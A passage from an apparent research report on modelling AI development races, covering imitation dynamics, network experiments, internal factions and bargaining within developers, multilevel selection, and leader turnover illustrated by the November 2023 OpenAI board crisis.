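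Cimpeanu and colleagues also forced some developers to play Safe permanently, starting with the best-connected ones, the hubs. In the dilemma zone, at p_r = 0.5, Safe behaviour rose sharply as they converted the hubs, then levelled off as they moved on to less connected developers. At p_r = 0.1, where the payoff from rushing is higher, converting hubs reduced Unsafe behaviour only gradually. In very long races, forcing only the largest hub (0.1% of the population) to play Safe was usually enough to make everyone Safe, even when that lowered the developers' payoffs.

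The paper suggests that a regulator could concentrate on a few influential developers. But the fixed developers had very little effect in a well-mixed population, and a frontier race between five companies that all watch each other resembles that population more than a network of 1,000 developers. Regulating the largest companies may still be sensible because they build the most powerful systems, whether or not smaller companies copy them.

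### Whether people copy whoever earns more

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on how networks affect cooperation among real people, in this case 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. The researchers placed 625 students on a square grid with four neighbours each, and 604 on an uneven network with two to 16 neighbours each.

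In each round, every student chose to cooperate or defect, and the same choice applied to all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. Simulations based on copying had predicted high cooperation with payoffs like these, particularly on uneven networks.

Cooperation followed nearly the same curve on both networks, starting at about 60%, soon dropping to about 40%, and settling at around 30%. The students' choices depended on how many of their neighbours had cooperated in the previous round and on whether they had cooperated themselves. Differences in payoff, which they could see on screen, did not predict their next move.

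Some of the same researchers had expected this. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) replaced copying with the behaviour people had shown in earlier experiments, and the simulated level of cooperation was then the same on every network. If people react to their neighbours' actions and ignore their earnings, a rich hub has no special influence. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) later fitted the data from the school experiment with a model in which players weigh self-interest against conforming to those around them. This model also leaves out copying the successful.

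This is a serious problem for the network results on AI races, but the experiment wasn't an exact test of them. The students played a simpler game with no finish line and no risk of a setback. They also saw each neighbour's payoff per link instead of the total, and in Cimpeanu's simulations uneven networks bring little benefit when developers compare payoffs per link. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would copy a hub if they could see its total payoff.

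Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, replied that networks help only under certain conditions. Theory that assumes agents copy one another predicts that cooperation will last if its benefit to each neighbour, divided by its cost per neighbour, exceeds the number of neighbours. They first tested this with 109 people recruited at Yale, who each had two neighbours on a virtual ring, with a benefit six times the cost. Cooperation stayed high when neighbours remained the same and declined when the researchers reshuffled them every round. A second experiment, with 1,163 people online, tried nine combinations of benefit and number of neighbours. Cooperation stabilised in the combinations that met the condition and kept declining in the others.

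The Spanish experiment also met the condition, and cooperation still collapsed. Rand and colleagues reasonably object that it ran each network only once, giving only two independent observations, and that high-school students may experiment more than older participants. But everyone on Rand's rings had the same number of neighbours, so their work shows that fixed neighbours can help but did not test the effect of hubs.

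Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested copying more directly by having 144 people play 50 rounds on small grids, with only some groups able to see what their neighbours earned. Players who could see this were more likely to switch when a neighbour had done better, and the effect grew with the size of the gap. This gives some support to the copying formula, although Grujić and Lenaerts accept that an emotional reaction to earning less could look the same. The game also met Rand's condition, so cooperation should have reached 45% to 60%, but it settled between 30% and 40% with or without the information.

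The experiments suggest that people copy success to some extent when they can see it, but too weakly to justify assuming that hubs will spread caution. Companies may copy more than students do, since studying competitors is part of their business. But they also face an obstacle that the students did not, because a rival's revenue is often public while its safety shortcuts may be secret.

### What copying means for five companies or two states

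Most of these simulations have at least 100 developers. The real race to build the most capable AI has far fewer, and the copying rule behaves differently in small populations.

With only two developers, the copying rule can change a developer's strategy only when one is Safe and the other is Unsafe. At p_r = 0.9, the Safe developer then earns 0.6 and the Unsafe one earns 15.2, so copying favours Unsafe. Two Safe developers would earn 51 each, but that payoff enters the comparison only in a large population, where a Safe developer meets many other Safe ones.

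If the prize is large enough to ignore the round payoffs, Han and colleagues' takeover formula favours Safe in a population of Z developers when

p_r > 1 − (Z − 2)/(s(3Z − 2)).

For very large populations this becomes the familiar 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5 and the usual payoffs, smaller populations give these results:

| Developers | Copying favours Safe above | Time spent Unsafe at p_r = 0.9, β = 0.01 | Time spent Unsafe at p_r = 0.9, β = 0.1 |
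|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no value of p_r | 54% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 43% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.78 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A modeller who applies the result for 100 developers to the United States and China would therefore predict caution, even though the same rule with two players produces mostly rushing. β also matters much more with two or five developers than with 100.

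Developers in the model copy each other after comparing payoffs from complete races, but if the first AI race ends in lasting dominance, there will be no second race in which to use the lesson. Copying is more plausible if each "race" is a single product generation, so that a company can see that a rival released early and did well, then shorten its own testing next time. Copying could also represent investors moving money from careful companies to faster ones, without any company changing its strategy. Neither reading works well for two states, which have no population of similar states to learn from and don't disappear after losing a round.

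### Alternatives to copying

Under **best response**, a developer chooses the action with the highest payoff against its rival's current action. This needs only two players and doesn't require a successful rival to imitate, but the developer must know the risks and payoffs. The modeller must also decide how far ahead the developer looks. A developer that considers one round at a time will rush even at p_r = 0.9, because the benefit of caution appears only over the whole race, as *Humans Are More Diverse* notes.

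If a developer considers the whole race at that risk, it does best by matching its rival. Suppose one developer starts Safe and the other Unsafe. If they take turns to reconsider, the first to move matches the other, and neither changes again. If they reconsider simultaneously, they swap strategies forever. This cycle results from the modeller's choice of timing and is not a prediction about AI companies.

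With **reinforcement learning**, an agent repeats whatever has worked well for it before. This suits a company that releases many products and gets feedback on each, and it requires no knowledge of rivals' earnings. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) proposes that learning explains how people play in network experiments. But Grujić and Lenaerts cite work in which the simplest learners cooperated less than real people do.

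Learning from experience works poorly for rare disasters. If each rushed release has a 10% chance of a serious setback, 59% of companies will get through five rushed releases without one and conclude that rushing is fine. If the setback is a catastrophe that ends the race, nobody learns from it.

**Forward planning** means choosing a strategy by working out how the whole race is likely to unfold, including how the rival will respond. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms this way, with capabilities that can advance beyond safety knowledge. In their pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. The firms avoid a disaster that neither has experienced, which a copier or a simple learner could not do. Pacing is easier to sustain when firms care more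 about future profits.

Planning seems to suit two governments or a few large laboratories best, because they employ people to think about their rivals' next moves. But it assumes that these people understand the race well, and it often allows more than one outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of hazards, for example, planning can lead to either racing or pacing, so a modeller needs some other reason to predict one of them. Real players may also follow simpler rules. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants were more likely to play Unsafe after their opponent did.

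Copying remains a reasonable way to model how habits spread through hundreds of smaller AI companies. For the leading companies or for states, a modeller would do better to start with agents that plan or react in a simple way to their rival, and to use copying as a comparison.

All these rules are harder to apply when the actor is divided. The copying formula, for example, needs one payoff for each company, but a sales department may judge a rival by its revenue while a safety team judges it by its accidents, so they may disagree about whether to copy it. The modeller must therefore decide whether the company learns as a whole or each part learns separately.

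## Putting factions and sub-units inside a developer or state

Each part of a divided developer has its own estimate of the risk and its own view of what counts as a good result. The developer must still choose either Safe or Unsafe in every round, so the modeller has to add a step in which the parts make that choice.

### What the modeller has to specify

The modeller first chooses the parts of the developer or state, such as a safety team and a product team, two camps on a board, or a president and a legislature. Each part then needs beliefs and wants, which are worth keeping separate because a new test result could settle a dispute about how dangerous a system is, but not one about how much danger is acceptable.

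Each part also needs a list of actions it can take. A safety team that can block a release has more influence than one that can only write a memo, even if both teams hold the same opinions. Some parts can propose a policy, while others can only vote on it, delay it, spend money or withhold a test result. Finally, the model needs an internal decision rule that combines the parts' opinions and actions into a decision by the developer or state.

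### Three opinions and four rules

The following example is this report's own illustration, not a published result. A developer plays the AI race game with the usual numbers (s = 1.5, a prize of 10,000 and 100 steps to the finish). Its product team puts the private risk p_r at 0.2, its management at 0.5 and its safety team at 0.9. All three want the developer to earn as much as possible, and all think the rival is equally likely to be Safe or Unsafe for the whole race.

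Playing Safe then earns 25.8 per round on average, halfway between the 51 it earns against a Safe rival and the 0.6 it earns against an Unsafe one. Playing Unsafe earns 114.7 × (1 − p_r) on average, so the product team expects 91.8 from it, management expects 57.4 and the safety team expects 11.5. Playing Safe earns more when p_r is above 0.78, the same threshold at which Safe behaviour spreads in a large population.

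| Internal decision rule | What the developer does | Single decision-maker who would do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Average the three estimates | Unsafe | One who puts p_r at 0.53 |
| Majority vote | Unsafe | One who puts p_r at 0.5 |
| Safety team can veto Unsafe | Safe | One who puts p_r at 0.9 |
| A randomly chosen part runs each race | Safe in a third of races | None with a fixed estimate |

As in the pizza shop, the outcome depends on the decision rule, even though everyone's opinions stay the same. The part with the middle estimate decides under a majority vote, and the most worried part decides under the veto. A unitary model could therefore reproduce either outcome by changing one number.

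The rule matters only if the threshold falls between the parts' estimates, which a modeller can check before writing any code. With five developers in the race, the threshold rises to 0.94. Even the safety team then prefers to rush, so it doesn't use its veto and all four rules give Unsafe.

The table also assumes that everyone reports their estimate honestly, but averaging gives them a reason to exaggerate. If the three estimates were 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the average would be 0.77 and the developer would rush. The safety team could prevent that by claiming to be certain of a setback, which would raise the average to 0.8. The product team could respond by claiming that there was no risk. Exaggerating achieves nothing in a majority vote between two options.

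### When division changes nothing

Averaging made the divided pizza shop behave like a shop with one owner, and a little algebra shows the same is true in the AI race game.

In the payoff table of *To regulate or not*, risk enters in a very simple way. Any strategy's expected payoff against a given rival has the form A − D × p_r, where A is what it earns if nothing goes wrong and D is the amount that p_r puts at stake. Suppose that part i of the developer estimates the risk at p_i and has a fixed weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1. If the developer judges each strategy by the weighted average of its parts' expected payoffs, that average is

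Σ w_i × (A − D × p_i) = A − D × Σ w_i p_i.

The right-hand side is the payoff a single decision-maker would expect if it estimated the risk as Σ w_i p_i, the weighted average of the estimates. In the example, the three parts expect payoffs of 91.8, 57.4 and 11.5 from rushing. These average 53.5, the same payoff a single decision-maker with a risk estimate of 0.53 would expect.

The same is true for every strategy and every rival. The divided developer therefore has the same best responses as the unitary one and copies others with the same probabilities. Simulations of the two would differ only by random noise.

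The argument also applies to disagreements about values if payoffs are linear in the disputed quantity. In Roussel and colleagues' race between two states, the president puts the harm from a catastrophe at 1 and the legislature puts it at 3. If the two have equal weight, they would act like a single government that puts the harm at 2. That is above the lower threshold, so the country would accept a pause if its rival paused too.

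**When risk builds up over time, averaging payoffs gives a different result from averaging risk estimates.** Suppose a company plans ten rushed releases, and its three parts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 5% and 30% per release. By these estimates, the chances of getting through all ten without a disaster are 90%, 60% and 3%, which average 51%. A single decision-maker with the average risk estimate of 12% would expect only a 28% chance. Averaging payoffs gives the optimists more weight because the most pessimistic part already gives the plan only a 3% chance, so raising its risk estimate further would hardly lower the average.

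**Averaging the teams' expected payoffs can also give a different result from averaging their beliefs when they disagree about two things at once.** Suppose the product team puts the risk at 0.7 and the prize at 18,000, while the safety team puts them at 0.9 and 2,000. If a modeller averages each quantity separately, the risk is 0.8 and the prize is 10,000, so the developer plays Safe. If the modeller averages the two teams' expected payoffs instead, Unsafe earns 31.9 and Safe earns 25.8, so the developer plays Unsafe. It acts as if the prize were 10,000 and the risk were only 0.72, because the team that expects the larger prize also expects the lower risk. This pattern seems likely in real companies, since people who expect a technology to be dangerous and unprofitable tend not to work on selling it.

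Even in these cases, a single decision-maker would choose the same plan if they were unsure which part was right and gave each part's view a probability equal to that part's weight. The single decision-maker and the divided actor differ only as evidence arrives. After ten releases without a disaster, the single decision-maker would give the 30% estimate a probability of just 2%, while a faction that believes in it could still have a third of the votes.

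### Four features that make a difference

A veto can preserve a risky policy as well as a cautious one. Suppose the developer is currently Safe and any change of policy needs the consent of both the product team and the safety team. At a speed advantage of s = 1.5, the safety team refuses to switch. Then a new technique raises the speed advantage to 4, which moves the threshold to 0.92. Both teams now prefer Unsafe, so the developer switches. If the speed advantage later falls back to 1.5, the safety team wants to return to Safe but the product team refuses. The developer stays Unsafe under the same conditions in which it was once Safe, which a single decision-maker with a fixed estimate would never do. States have similar inertia. Congress and the president normally both have to accept a new law, so a rule on chip exports can outlast the majority that passed it.

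The power to propose also matters. *The War Trap* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1981) treats a country's decision to go to war as the choice of one strong leader, who can veto any war. *Advice and Consent* (Haney, Herzberg and Wilson, 1992) adds a group of advisers, who must agree on a proposal before the leader can accept or reject it. In one case, the order of proposals can determine whether the process ends at the leader's favourite policy or some distance from it. In another, the existing policy stays in place because the leader dislikes every change that a majority of the advisers would support.

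A simple version shows how this could happen in an AI company. The company currently does eight weeks of safety testing. The chief executive wants 12, and three advisers want two, four and 20. The advisers who want two and four weeks would vote down any increase, so a proposal for 12 never reaches the chief executive, who would veto any cut. Testing stays at eight weeks, although none of the four wants that. If the chief executive listened only to the adviser who wants 20 weeks, that adviser could propose just under 16 and get it, because that is slightly closer to 12 than eight is. This change in whose advice counts would nearly double the testing time, even with everyone's preferences unchanged.

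A faction's influence can also depend on the developer's position in the race. Suppose the safety team has 80% of the weight while the developer is level or ahead, but only a third when it is behind. The weighted estimate is 0.79 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, so the developer is careful until it falls behind. If two such developers start a quarter of a step apart, the one behind overtakes the other in every round. Each rushes half of the time, so it faces half the private risk it would face if both developers had fixed equal weights and rushed throughout. A real company that showed this pattern need not be divided, because *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that falling behind also pushes individual people, who have no factions, towards Unsafe.

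In a model with factions, a product team can hide a test result from management. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and a test reveals which, but the test works only half of the time. A unitary developer would play Safe in a quarter of cases, when the test works and shows a risk of 0.9. If a product team instead runs the test and reports only good news, management, knowing this, treats silence as a bad sign and raises its estimate of the risk from 0.5 to 0.63. That is still below the 0.78 needed for it to play Safe, so the developer never does. Hiding bad results works only because the test is unreliable. If the test always worked, management would know that silence meant bad news and would stop the release.

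A standard economic model of lobbying shows how competition for a budget can leave safety work with too few resources. Two teams compete for computing power, and each team's share equals its share of the total lobbying effort. In equilibrium, each team's share is proportional to how much it values computing power. If extra computing power is worth three times as much to the product team as to the safety team, perhaps because of bonuses, the safety team gets 25%. If proper testing needs 40%, the developer plays Unsafe, even if both teams put the risk at 0.9. Alarming news about the risk would not help unless it also changed what the teams gained from computing power, an effect that a unitary model treating safety as a response to risk would leave out.

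### Bargaining between factions

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita also built the best-known computer model of how factions bargain over a policy. (He is not the Bueno de Mesquita who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*.) It goes by the name of the expected utility model, or the challenge model. Arregui Moreno (2006), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Mechanisms in the EU Decision Making Process*, gives a plain account of it, which in outline goes as follows:

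1. Put the disputed policy on a numerical scale. Give each faction a position on the scale, an amount of influence, and a salience, which measures how much it cares about the issue.
2. Multiply influence by salience to get each faction's weight, and find the weighted median position. The factions treat this as the likely outcome.
3. For every pair of factions, work out whether each would expect to gain by challenging the other to adopt its position.
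4. Estimate how willing each faction is to take risks, and adjust the expected gains.
5. Compare the two sides' expectations. If both expect to gain, they clash. If only one does, the other compromises or gives in. If neither does, nothing happens.
6. Let each faction accept the challenge that requires the smallest move. Repeat from the new positions, usually for about three rounds, and take the final weighted median as the forecast.

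The expected gain from a challenge in step 3 is

r × [P × win + (1 − P) × lose] + (1 − r) × win − (value of not challenging).

r is the chance that the other faction resists, which the model sets equal to that faction's salience. P is the chance of winning if it resists, and depends on how much weight the remaining factions would put behind each side.

Suppose an AI company is deciding how many months to test a system before release, with these invented inputs:

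| Faction | Preferred testing time | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | 0 months | 50 | 0.6 | 30 |
| Management | 3 months | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Safety team | 12 months | 30 | 0.9 | 27 |

The weighted median position is three months, which is management's position. The safety team would have only a 31% chance of winning a fight with management, because the product team would side with management. On the model's scale, the safety team would gain 1.5 if it won and lose 1.5 if it lost. But management cares so little about the issue that there is a 70% chance it will give in without a fight. If the safety team is neutral about risk and expects no change if it stays quiet, its expected gain from a challenge is therefore 0.88. Management's expected gain from challenging the safety team is also positive, at 0.66, so the model predicts a clash.

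This detail makes the model attractive because it lets a weak faction that cares a great deal win against a strong one that is busy with something else. That is a realistic feature of organisations, and a majority vote leaves it out.

The model's main weakness is that outsiders struggle to reproduce it. Bueno de Mesquita never published the code, which belongs to his former firm. In *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, Scholz, Calbert and Smith reconstructed the model from three decades of papers and tested their version on a published example from 1994, in which ten European countries negotiated over how long to wait before applying emission standards to medium-sized cars. Their version largely matched the published diagrams of who expected to gain from challenging whom. On an example from 1997, its results were very different from the published ones.

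The forecasts were also unstable. Bueno de Mesquita reported a predicted delay that settled at 9.05 years, close to the actual 8.83. In the reconstruction by Scholz and colleagues, the median was 8.4 years after one round, stayed at 9.9 for the next four, then moved to 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. They saw no reason in the algorithm to expect it to settle, so the forecast depends on when the modeller stops. The results also depended on the assumed probability that a faction keeps its position if nobody challenges it. Changing this from 1 to 0.5 (both values appear in Bueno de Mesquita's own papers) turned some countries' expected gains into losses or the reverse. Scholz and colleagues concluded that it was too early to build software agents on the model.

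The model's record of predictions is better than this suggests, but harder to interpret. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) cites Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, who found that the model and the agency's experts both predicted the right direction about 90% of the time. The model predicted the exact outcome about 60% of the time, twice as often as the experts who had supplied its inputs. The psychologist Philip Tetlock objected that beating individual experts is easy, because a simple average of opinions often does it too.

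Data from the European Union allow a direct comparison with averaging. The political scientist Christopher Achen found that the average of the initial positions, weighted by influence and salience, predicted EU decisions about as well as any of the more elaborate models he looked at. Bueno de Mesquita replied with results from a newer version of his model, which adds a measure of each side's willingness to compromise:

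| EU issues tested | Mean error, newer model | Mean error, weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 issues with full data | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| 37 issues with no earlier EU policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 19.4 |
| All 162 issues | 22.8 | 22.5 |

The newer model does better on the smaller sets, which Bueno de Mesquita considers fairer tests because the EU usually settles matters more cooperatively than his model assumes. But nine issues are very few, and on the full set the bargaining adds nothing to the average accuracy. In *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, Slapin argues that the EU data cannot distinguish between most of the competing models once measurement error is taken into account.

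Internal division is most likely to make no difference to a simulated AI race when factions settle on roughly the weighted average of what they want, because the modeller could then replace them with one decision-maker who wants that policy. The evidence from EU ministers may not apply to an AI company with a chief executive, but a modeller who adds bargaining should at least run a version with the weighted average for comparison.

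A company's factions can also trade across issues. The expected utility model leaves out these trades because it treats each issue separately. Arregui Moreno describes a rival model in which two sides make binding swaps. For instance, the safety team might accept a smaller budget in return for a later release. A swap is possible if the two sides disagree on both issues and differ in which one they care about more.

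To turn the expected utility model into an AI race model, a researcher would have to put a copy inside each developer and run it again as the race develops. The race in *Humans Are More Diverse* would be a convenient host. Companies there choose again in every round without knowing when the race will end, so the factions could bargain between rounds. The researcher would need three further rules:

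- a rule that converts the agreed policy into speed and risk, such as how many steps a month of testing costs
- a rule that changes the factions' positions and salience after events in the race, because the original model takes these from expert interviews about one decision
- a limit on how many rounds of bargaining fit into one round of the race, since the forecast may never settle.

### Competition inside groups and between them

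The expected utility model suits a company with three or four identifiable factions. A company also has hundreds of employees who each decide how carefully to work. Biologists model this kind of situation as selection at two levels, in which members compete within their group while the groups compete with each other.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022) study a population of many large groups whose members either cooperate or defect. In an AI company, cooperating could mean doing safety work that benefits the whole firm but delays one's promotion. Defectors earn more than cooperators in the same group, so defection spreads inside every group. But groups with more cooperators earn more on average, and successful groups replace unsuccessful ones.

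Let x be the share of cooperators in a group, and let f be the density of groups with that share at a given time. The core equation is

∂f/∂t = −∂/∂x [x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D) f] + λ f [G − Ḡ].

The first term describes competition inside groups. Defectors' payoff π_D is larger than cooperators' payoff π_C, so this term pushes every group towards full defection. The second term describes competition between groups, which increases the number of groups whose average payoff G is above the population average Ḡ. The parameter λ measures how strong competition between groups is relative to competition inside them.

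Cooperation survives in the long run if λ is greater than

λ* = θ × (defector's advantage in a fully cooperative group) / (full cooperation's advantage over full defection for the group).

The number θ is larger when few groups start close to full cooperation. Suppose cooperating lowers a member's payoff by 1 and raises a colleague's by 3, and groups start evenly spread between no cooperation and full cooperation, so θ is 1. A lone defector among cooperators gains 1, and a fully cooperative group gets 2 more per member than a fully defecting one, so λ* is 0.5. The population ends up with half of the possible gain from cooperation at λ = 1, and with 90% at λ = 5.

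**A group structure that helps cooperation in an isolated group can harm it once groups compete.** Suppose members interact only with k neighbours and, when someone leaves, that person's neighbours compete to fill the place. In an isolated group, cooperation then needs a benefit-to-cost ratio above k, so small neighbourhoods work best. A ratio above 3 is enough with three neighbours, but no ratio is enough if everyone mixes freely.

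When groups compete with λ = 5 and θ = 1, free mixing needs a ratio of only 1.20. Three neighbours raise this to 1.26, so small neighbourhoods now make cooperation slightly harder to sustain. They help only if k is greater than 2λ/θ, which is ten in this case. This is because the threshold λ* depends on how well a defector does in an almost fully cooperative group, and small neighbourhoods can increase the defector's advantage. The direction of this effect matters more than its size here. Other arrangements, such as pairing cooperators with each other or punishing known defectors, help in both settings.

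Cooney and colleagues also find that demanding too much effort can undermine cooperation. In another version of the model, cooperators contribute a set level of effort, and 5 is the best level for the group. If λ = 1, θ = 1 and defectors contribute nothing, requiring 5 makes defecting so tempting that cooperation dies out. Requiring 2.5 sustains some cooperation and gives the best long-run result. By analogy, a safety procedure that takes half the week could protect a company less than a shorter one that staff follow, if competition between companies is too weak to keep staff from skipping the longer one.

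Strong competition between groups doesn't guarantee a good result either. Sometimes a group does best with a mixture, just as an AI company would not want all of its staff to do safety work. If the costs and benefits stay the same as before, but each member's payoff falls by 1.5 when two cooperators meet, a group earns most when two thirds of its members cooperate. Yet in the model, the population settles at one third cooperating, however strong the competition between groups becomes. Groups with one third cooperating earn exactly as much as fully cooperative groups, and the population's average payoff can never rise above that level.

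In this model a group's success depends only on its own members, whereas in a race it also depends on the rival. *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (Alexiou and Cooney, 2024) comes closer to a race by making groups compete in pairs. Each group's chance of winning depends on the make-up of both groups, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. Simulations suggest that the ceiling on the average payoff remains. But Alexiou and Cooney also prove that any amount of competition between groups eventually leads to full cooperation if cooperation is self-sustaining inside a group once enough members cooperate, and cooperative groups tend to win. A company whose staff are careful because their colleagues are careful would meet the first condition.

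The second condition is harder to meet for AI. Both papers assume that competition between groups favours cooperative groups, but in an AI race it may favour reckless ones. Even at p_r = 0.9, an Unsafe developer in the AI race game earns far more than its Safe rival. Selection within companies and selection between them would then both favour Unsafe behaviour.

That result depends on the game's rule that a Safe developer gets no prize even if its Unsafe rival suffers a setback. If the survivor took the prize instead, the Safe developer would win 90% of these contests, and competition between companies would favour caution. Modellers need to settle this rule before building a two-level race model, because it can reverse the result.

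The model would also need to link staff behaviour to the race. In one simple version, a company with a share x of careful staff advances s − (s − 1)x steps per round and faces a private risk of (1 − x) × p_r. Replacing one company with a copy of another also needs an interpretation. It could represent a takeover, or a failing company hiring its rival's managers and adopting their methods.

The hardest problem is again the small number of competitors. For a finite population, Cooney and colleagues give a formula for how strong selection between groups must be, relative to selection inside them, before cooperation has the better chance of taking over. With the costs and benefits used above, and without the penalty for two cooperators meeting, it is

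(n − 1) / (2(m − 2)),

where m is the number of groups and n is the number of members in each. A hundred groups of ten need a relative strength of only 0.05. Five companies with 1,000 employees each need 167. For two states the formula divides by zero, and no amount of competition between them is enough.

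## Modelling a change of leader

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and by the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back. The crisis is useful to modellers because several of the people involved have since described it under oath, although it is still unclear from their accounts what the dispute was about.

### Five days at OpenAI

Four of OpenAI's six directors removed the other two, Altman and company president Greg Brockman, from the board and dismissed Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive.

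The decision to dismiss Altman was soon reversed. Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman quit in protest and Murati moved to rehire Altman. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees. Sutskever changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board.

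The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people about Altman's dismissal. OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. A model that represents the dismissal as a conflict between a cautious board and a chief executive in a hurry would not fit this finding. WilmerHale also found that the board was entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. Two directors of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the review (OpenAI, 2023), so it was not fully independent of the dispute, although Sutskever later testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence.

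More evidence came from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever describes sending the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. Many of the claims came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked them with the other people involved. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

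At the trial in May 2026, Toner said no single event had caused Altman's dismissal and described a pattern that included resisting the board's oversight. Altman rejected the accusations of dishonesty (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati accused Altman of creating chaos but had still wanted him to stay because she feared the company would fall apart (The Standard, *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos distrust*).

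Part of Murati's testimony does connect the dispute to safety. She said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Futurism's *Under Oath*). Sutskever's memo appears to cover the same episode, but he admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. The trial did not settle whether Altman had been honest, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, DW reported.

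The timing of the dismissal depended on who sat on the board. Sutskever had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with him. A majority became possible when several directors left in quick succession. It would therefore be better to link a leader's monthly chance of losing office to the make-up of the board, which outsiders can observe, than to give every leader the same chance.

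The board also had enough votes to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. A model in which the board decides by majority vote would therefore reproduce Altman's dismissal on Friday but not his return on Tuesday. It would need another step in which employees and investors respond.

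A change of leader can reduce the number of competitors. That weekend, OpenAI's directors discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival developer whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Race models usually fix the number of developers at the start, so they leave out mergers, and a merger could have been this crisis's largest effect on the race.

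Altman was away from OpenAI too briefly to show how a new leader affects safety work. Researchers have since simulated the crisis with language models in the main roles. An ordinary race model, however, needs an explicit rule for what new leaders do, and the choice of rule can determine the result.

### One turnover rate, three outcomes

In an example made up for this report, two developers start by playing Safe, and each then copies the other's previous action every round. In each round, each developer also has a 5% chance of getting a new leader who changes its action.

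Suppose first that new leaders can change the action in either direction. If the chance that a developer is Safe in one round is p, its chance of being Safe in the next is

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p).

The chance of Safe play in round n is ½ + ½(0.9)^n, so its distance from one half shrinks by 10% every round.

Now suppose that new leaders can change Safe to Unsafe but not the reverse, perhaps because boards appoint them to catch up with a rival. The chance of Safe play is then (0.95)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows.

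In the third version, a careless new leader lasts only one round. The rival overlooks the slip because the person responsible has left, and the developer returns to Safe under the next leader.

| Effect of new leaders | Safe in round 9 | Safe in round 50 | Safe in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the action in either direction | 69% | 50% | 50% |
| Only turn Safe into Unsafe | 63% | 8% | 0% |
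| Slip once, leave and are forgiven | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Most of the harm in the first two versions comes from developers copying each other's last move. If one developer slips and plays Unsafe once, its rival plays Unsafe in the next round, while the first developer copies the rival's earlier Safe move. They keep swapping moves, so one of them is Unsafe in every round until another new leader interrupts the pattern.

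**The first two versions do not need a change of leader.** A developer with one permanent leader who makes the same mistakes in 5% of rounds would produce the same percentages. In the third version, rivals can see who is in charge, which a unitary model leaves out. A rival could also reach 95% by forgiving every isolated slip, but a developer could then exploit this by occasionally cheating on purpose. Forgiving only after the leader has gone gives developers less reason to cheat.

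The example fits a long race better than a short race for a large prize, because in the short race forgiveness comes too late to help a developer that has already fallen behind.

### Punishing the leader and not the country

The political scientists Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith developed the idea behind the third version in *Punishing the Prince* (2008). In their theory, when a leader breaks an agreement, other states refuse to cooperate with that leader but resume cooperation with the successor. This gives the country's citizens a reason to remove a leader who cheats. Leaders who are easy to remove therefore have more reason to keep their agreements. If a leader is hard to remove, a damaged relationship can last until that leader leaves office.

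The forgiving version of the example assumed that careless leaders leave after one round. If instead a careless leader replaces a careful one with probability 0.05 per round, then leaves with probability 0.1 per round, each developer has a careless leader a third of the time. If each developer plays Unsafe while its rival has a careless leader, and neither treats retaliation as a new offence, each plays Safe only when both have careful leaders. This happens in (2/3)² = 44% of rounds. If careless leaders leave with probability 0.5 per round, the figure rises to 83%.

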